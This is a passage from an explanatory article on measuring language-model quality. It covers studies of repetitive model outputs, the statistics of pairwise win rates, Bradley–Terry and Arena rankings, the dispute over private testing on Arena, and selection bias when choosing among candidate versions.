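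In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues estimated this effect using answers that the original researchers had shared with them. Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and sorted them by main idea. Pairs of answers with different main ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues also used a clustering program to group answers to 50 prompts. Pairs from different groups had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% exceeded 0.8. A similarity above 0.8 therefore does not prove that two answers express the same idea.

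The 79% describes averages over whole sets of answers, so these percentages don't directly contradict it. A fairer comparison is with the original study's result for min-p sampling, a way of choosing words designed to increase variety. Even then, 61.2% of individual pairs exceeded 0.8, about three times the 20% and twice the 32%. Some real repetition evidently remains, though Schaeffer and colleagues consider it smaller than the original comparison suggested. They can't tell how much of it comes from repeated ideas and how much from a shared style.

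Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's best-known example, in which answers to a request for a metaphor about time appeared to fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. They collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each compared time to. "River" appeared in 80.5% of them and "weaver" in 13.6%. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares for all metaphors add up to more than 100%. Of the 2,150 original answers they could examine, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving.

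The description of two groups was therefore wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more original. If the company drew two of the 750 answers at random, both would contain a river about 65% of the time. But answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this example overstates how repetitive models are on other subjects.

A model that occasionally produces many other metaphors may produce them more often with a different prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings, including one that described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified by idea. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify rose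 from 20% to around 40%. Some of the unclassified answers may have been more inventive and others merely obscure. The experiment shows that a prompt can change variety, but the researchers didn't measure quality, so it doesn't show whether readers would welcome the change.

Jiang and colleagues have since narrowed some of the claims in their paper. They first wrote that the answers "form just two primary clusters", but the caption now refers to "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". They also now call the comparison with random pairs "not a matched baseline". They originally concluded that developers needed more general solutions in training, but now describe changes to how models generate answers as an important part of the solution, alongside training. They still report that average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

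### What a human baseline would add

Neither team compared the models with people answering the same prompts. People might also choose the river often, since it has been a common metaphor for time since antiquity. If half of them would, and everyone then relied on assistants that mention a river 80.5% of the time, the share of metaphors without a river would fall from 50% to 19.5%. If 80% of people would have mentioned a river anyway, that share would barely change.

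A human baseline would also help evaluators interpret the similarity scores. If 60% of pairs written by different people exceeded 0.8, the models' 61.2% would look ordinary. If only 25% did, the models would be much more repetitive than people. Readers could mark which pairs express the same idea, and evaluators could then base the threshold on those judgments instead of convention.

Fifty answers from one person would probably be more alike than single answers from 50 people. Answers from 50 people are the better comparison for a model's answers if the concern is what a whole class or readership produces. The people and the models should also have the same instructions and length limit, since a four-word answer and a paragraph will differ for reasons unrelated to the ideas in them.

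Collecting genuine human answers has also become difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with paid online participants but didn't use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Supervised writing sessions would be more reliable, though slower and more expensive. Stories posted before chatbots became common are another possible source, but models may have learned from them.

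An assistant whose ideas were as varied as people's wouldn't necessarily be good enough. Many people ask for help with a poem or a speech because their own first idea is a cliché, and such an assistant would often return the same cliché.

The company doesn't need a human baseline to find out whether B is more repetitive than A. It could ask each version for 50 metaphors about time, have readers discard the bad ones and group the rest by idea. Counting the groups isn't enough, because it treats an idea that appears once like one that appears 40 times. Schaeffer and colleagues use an effective number of ideas instead, the exponential of the entropy:

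N = e^(−Σ p × ln p)

where p is each idea's share of the answers. Suppose all 50 answers from each version are acceptable and both versions use the same five metaphors. A uses each of them ten times, so its effective number is 5. B writes 42 rivers and uses the other four metaphors twice each, so its effective number is about 1.9. If readers like the river best, B could win 54% of the pairwise comparisons and still be the worse choice for the teacher with 30 pupils.

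## From individual judgments to a claim of improvement

Even if the company has chosen suitable prompts, judges and criteria, its 54% comes from one sample of 1,000 comparisons, and another 1,000 would almost certainly give a different figure. Before announcing an improvement, it has to work out how much chance alone could have shifted the result.

### The margin of error

If the comparisons are independent, the standard error of a win rate p from n comparisons is

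√( p × (1 − p) / n )

which measures how much the win rate typically varies from one sample to the next. For 54% of 1,000 it is 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 51% to 57%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true win rate in about 95% of tests. If A and B were equally likely to win, a split at least as uneven as 540 to 460 would occur only about 1% of the time.

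The comparisons may not be independent, however. If the 1,000 judgments came from 200 prompts with five raters each, raters who saw the same two answers would tend to agree, and the fifth opinion would add less than the first. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, is 0 if votes on the same prompt are no more alike than votes on different prompts, and 1 if raters of the same prompt always agree. With m votes per prompt, the variance of the win rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

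1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. The 1,000 judgments are then equivalent to about 455 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 49% to 59%. Since the interval now includes 50%, the company can't rule out that A is as good as B. The company can also average the five votes on each prompt and compute the interval from the 200 averages, which gives the right interval without estimating ρ.

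Hiring more raters for the same prompts helps little. Even with unlimited raters, 200 prompts would give the equivalent of only 200 / 0.3, or about 667, independent comparisons. One rater on each of 1,000 prompts would give 1,000.

Votes by the same rater can also be correlated. If ten people with different tastes each made 100 comparisons, a correlation of 0.05 among each person's votes would increase the margin of error from 3 percentage points to about 7.5.

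Some of the agreement on a prompt comes from the particular answers the models happened to generate. For example, B's letter to the landlord may have been unusually good that time. If this accounts for 0.1 of the 0.3, having each of the five raters judge a newly generated pair of answers would lower ρ to 0.2 and make the 1,000 judgments equivalent to 556 independent ones. New prompts are still better for estimating the win rate, but repeated sampling is most useful for questions about a single prompt. If one in ten of B's answers includes advice to stop paying rent, a test that samples one answer will miss it 90% of the time.

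Allowing ties makes the result a little more precise, because raters who see no difference don't have to guess. With the 400 wins, 280 ties and 320 losses described earlier, counting ties as half a win gives 54% with a margin of 2.6 points instead of 3.1. Dropping the ties gives 55.6% with a margin of 3.6. Both results are about three standard errors above 50%, so they are equally good evidence that B is ahead. But a company that counted ties as half a win last year and dropped them this year could mistake the change of method for progress.

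### Detectable gains and worthwhile gains

A test can easily miss a small improvement. To have an 80% chance (a power of 80%) of showing that a true lead of d isn't luck, the company needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

independent comparisons. For a true win rate of 52%, d is 0.02 and n is about 4,900. With five raters per prompt and a ρ of 0.3, it would need 2.2 times as many judgments, or about 10,800.

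With 1,000 independent comparisons, the power to detect a true win rate of 52% is only 24%. A significant result would also overstate the improvement, because the measured win rate has to reach 53.1% to be statistically significant. If many companies tested versions with a true win rate of 52% and announced only significant results, the average announced win rate would be 54%.

A very large test has the opposite problem. With a million comparisons, the company could detect a win rate of 50.2%, but so small a gain would hardly be worth having if B were slower or more expensive. The company should therefore decide in advance how large a gain would justify the change. If it settles on a win rate of 53%, an interval of 51% to 57% shows that B is ahead but not that it is far enough ahead. A result of 52% from 1,000 comparisons wouldn't show that the versions are equally good, because its interval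 extends to 55%.

### Rating three or more models

A company with several versions needs a way to combine the results of different pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, which described a rater's choice between two answers in the first section, can also give each model a rating, θ. The chance that model i beats model j is then

1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

This implies that odds multiply. If B beats A 54% of the time, its odds are 54 to 46, or 1.17. If a third version, C, beats B 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5. C's odds against A should then be 1.17 × 1.5 = 1.76, a win rate of 64%. The model gives this prediction even if nobody has compared C with A.

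The prediction can be wrong. Suppose the company compares C with A 1,000 times, and each wins 500. No set of ratings fits all three results exactly, so the usual method, maximum likelihood, finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

| Comparison | Actual win rate | Win rate implied by the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 54% | 49.3% |
| C against B | 60% | 55.3% |
| C against A | 50% | 54.7% |

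B now has a lower rating than A, although it won their direct comparison. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the order of total wins, and C has 1,100, A has 960 and B has 940. If the company only wants to know whether to replace A with B, B's 54% win rate against A is better evidence than the ratings.

The rating model assumes that each version has a single strength, regardless of opponent, prompt or judge. It would reduce B's 60% on coding and 48% on writing to one rating difference that fits neither. It also can't represent a cycle in which most judgments favour A over B, B over C and C over A. The ratings are comparable only if a chain of comparisons links all the language models and the choice of pairings doesn't favour any of them.

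### How Arena ranks models

The best-known ranking of this kind is Arena, the website where visitors compare models. It started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became known as Chatbot Arena. In 2025 it became a company called LMArena and raised $100 million, according to LMArena. It has since shortened its name to Arena. In 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. It earns money by selling evaluations, including to developers whose models it ranks, according to its *FAQ*.

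A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes. The site then reveals the names and doesn't count later votes on that pair. Unlike the company's raters, voters judge answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted. But they have chosen to visit the site, and they may not check the claims in the answers.

Arena removes some votes before calculating scores. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a limit on very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. It also describes filters that exclude prompts that try to reveal a model's identity and people who vote arbitrarily. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats, converting 10% of these chats into comparisons. In these comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the developer whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias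 to its scoring formula.

It uses the same technique to adjust for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley–Terry formula: length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. With length alone, the chance that model i wins becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ + γ × z)))

where z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. This makes 20 extra tokens count for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (z = 0.02) but a lot between answers of 20 and 40 (z = 0.33). The votes determine γ, the effect of length. If γ were 0.5, an answer twice as long as its rival would win 54% of the time between equally strong models.

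Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may also be better, for instance when they show the reasoning behind a solution. In that case the adjustment discounts some real quality, as the simpler length correction for LLM judges can.

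Arena converts its ratings to a scale on which a gap of d points corresponds to a win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

B's 54% win rate would be a 28-point lead on Arena's scale. Gaps at the top of Arena's ranking are often much smaller. In one snapshot, the top two models, both from Google, scored 1550 ± 13 and 1547 ± 7. That 3-point gap corresponds to a win rate of 50.4%, and confirming it would take more than 100,000 direct comparisons.

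To show this uncertainty, Arena gives each model a rank spread as well as a rank. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. To calculate its worst possible rank, Arena also counts the models whose intervals overlap its own. Both Google models had a spread of first to third, so the ranking didn't establish which was best.

In July 2026 Arena began scoring new models before enough people had voted on them. Its AutoEval system uses a reward model trained on past votes to compare a new model's answers with those of existing models. For models released after the training data ended, Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 between AutoEval's scores and scores from live votes. Those models vary widely in strength, so the correlation is weak evidence that AutoEval can rank models of similar strength. When two models were more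 than 10 points apart, the system picked the better one more than 90% of the time. A 10-point gap means the better model is expected to win 51.4% of comparisons. Arena treats models within 5 points of each other as indistinguishable even with live votes.

Arena also added a factuality measure that month. It extracted over 2 million claims from models' answers and had search agents estimate whether each was true. Users can now see a ranking that combines these estimates with votes, with factuality counting for 25% by default. As that weight increases, OpenAI's GPT models tend to rise or hold steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models tend to fall or hold steady. Arena found only a weak correlation between factuality and human preference, so a single preference rating can hide differences in factuality. A tenant who needs the correct notice period and one who wants a pleasant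 letter could reasonably use different rankings. LMArena had earlier built a tool that produces a separate ranking for each prompt.

### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ratings.

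Removing two of the 57,477 human votes (0.003%) in a Chatbot Arena dataset changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both removed votes, the version that moved into first place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such votes are influential because a vote's effect on a model's rating depends on the difference between the result and the predicted probability of winning. That difference is 0.9 when a model with a 90% chance of winning loses, compared with 0.5 when a model loses to an equal.

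Arena's data still have value despite this finding. Removing two votes at random would rarely change anything, and the two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games (0.015%) also changed the top team, so some of this sensitivity comes from ranking close competitors. The result is a good reason to ignore who is first when the gap is tiny. Ranking models by confidence intervals helps but doesn't remove the problem, since Huang and colleagues also found cases in which a model lost its place as sole leader in such a ranking.

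The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, was much sturdier. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude-v1 in first place required removing 92 of 3,355 expert votes (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and better questions made the ranking sturdier, but MT-bench also had only six models, and rankings are sturdier when models are further apart. For the same reason, the company's direct comparison is sturdier than the top of Arena. Putting A ahead would require removing 81 of B's 540 wins, although removing 19 would make B's lead statistically insignificant.

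### The dispute over private tests

Huang and colleagues accepted the votes as they were. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) questioned how models got onto Arena. The researchers combined records of 2 million comparisons covering 243 models and found that some developers had tested many private versions under code names. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. A developer could then publish a score for the version it chose without disclosing the others. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

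Researchers submitted the same small Cohere model to Arena twice to find out how much luck could affect its score. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the difference was ordinary noise because the intervals of about ±20 points overlapped. Identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

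The two sides disagreed about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report that their simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. If 27 identical versions had scores as uncertain as those of Cohere's two copies, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average, equivalent to a 53% win rate against an equally good model. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how uncertain each score is and how much the versions actually differ.

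Arena also argued that helping developers find their best version is good, and that new votes after release remove the bias. Both points are reasonable, but if earlier votes stay in the calculation, the bias fades gradually, and an equal number of new votes only halves it. A version can also please Arena's voters more without being better for other users. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the tested version of Llama 4 was customised to appeal to human preferences. Arena then added the publicly released model to the site.

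Singh and colleagues' other main complaint was unequal access to data. They estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena's test prompts and OpenAI 20.4%, partly because the site showed their models more often. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, regardless of developer, to give visitors better answers. It also said that open models' share was 40.9%, not the 8.8% the paper reported. The current version of the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose developers publish only the weights. These add up to 38.6%, so little disagreement remains about the shares themselves.

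Access to Arena's prompts can help developers raise a model's score on similar tests. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an LLM judge. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but the correlation may not hold for a model trained to do well on such prompts. The experiment is good evidence that a model can improve much more on one kind of test than on other tasks.

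Arena later changed some of its rules. Since September 2025, if people voted on a model anonymously before its release, Arena has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models while officially listing 47 as retired, and it now keeps a public list of retired models. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's current policy, doesn't let developers stop a test of a public model once it has begun, but it sets no fixed limit on how many private versions they may test and withdraw. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and suggested a maximum of three private versions at a time.

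### Why the best of many versions disappoints

The company can have the same problem without any public ranking. Suppose its developers train 20 candidates for version B, compare each with A on 1,000 prompts, and keep the one with the highest win rate. If all 20 are as good as A, the highest win rate will still average 53%, and there is a 12% chance that at least one candidate reaches 54%. The interval around the 54% is calculated as if the developers had tested only one candidate, so it would be misleading.

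Real candidates differ, so choosing the best usually finds a better one. Suppose their true win rates against A average 50% and have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The standard error of each test is 1.6 points, so the measured win rates have a standard deviation of

√(1² + 1.58²) = 1.87 points

The highest of 20 such results is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation here is also 1.87 points, so the highest result averages 50 + 1.87 × 1.87, or 53.5%. Real differences account for only 1² / 1.87², or 29%, of the variance between the results. The chosen candidate's true win rate is therefore about 51.0% on average, so the selection was worthwhile, but more than two thirds of the apparent gain was luck.

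Reusing the same prompts for each new version also makes the test less reliable, because developers can fix the specific weaknesses it reveals. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 prompts ask for letters to landlords, and the developers notice that B wins only 40% of them. They train it on similar letters until it wins 90%. The 20 extra wins raise its overall win rate by 2 points. If such letters make up only 0.4% of real use, the gain for users is 0.2 points. The letters are better and nobody has cheated, but the test exaggerates the gain for users. After several rounds of this, a further gain on these prompts is weak evidence of a gain elsewhere.

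### Testing the version that was chosen

The usual remedy is to choose a version with one set of prompts and measure it with another that the developers haven't seen. In the example with 20 candidates, a new test would give about 51% on average instead of 53.5%. The new test would have to be large, because detecting a true 51% takes about 19,600 comparisons. Its prompts should also come from recent use. If the company keeps adjusting B in response to the results, the new set gradually becomes another development set.

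New prompts don't correct a bias in the judge. If the LLM judge that picked among the 20 candidates favours long answers, it probably picked a wordy candidate and will favour it again on new prompts. The company therefore needs a held-out judge, one not used in training or in choosing B. Another LLM may make the same mistakes, so people with enough time and information are safer for the final test. AutoEval raises the same concern. Arena suggests using it to shortlist models before a full evaluation, but a model that a developer picked this way will tend to have an inflated AutoEval score. New human votes are a better check, although voters may share some of the preferences that the reward model learned from them.

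Decisions made after seeing the results can also make a new version look better when it isn't. If the company checks its win rate after every 100 comparisons and stops as soon as the lead is significant, the chance of declaring a difference between two equal versions within 1,000 comparisons rises from 5% to about 19%. The company also gets more chances to find a favourable result if it decides afterwards whether to drop ties, adjust for length or exclude some prompts. It should write down these choices, the number of comparisons and the smallest worthwhile gain before anyone votes.

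Sometimes a measure is so faulty that keeping it would be worse than changing it. Arena's newer ranking of agents included a steerability score, which measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Models that made more mistakes had more opportunities to score, and a model that was right the first time got no credit. In September 2026 Arena changed the definition, explained why, and promised to recalculate earlier scores. Reporting results under both definitions lets readers see how much of a change in rank comes from the models and how much from the new formula.

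A sound final test for the company might use 2,200 new prompts with one rater each, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 53%. If B won 51.5%, the interval would run from 49.4% to 53.6%. The company should then report the result as inconclusive rather than collect another 1,000 comparisons in the hope of a clearer lead, unless its plan had allowed for a second round and adjusted the calculation accordingly.
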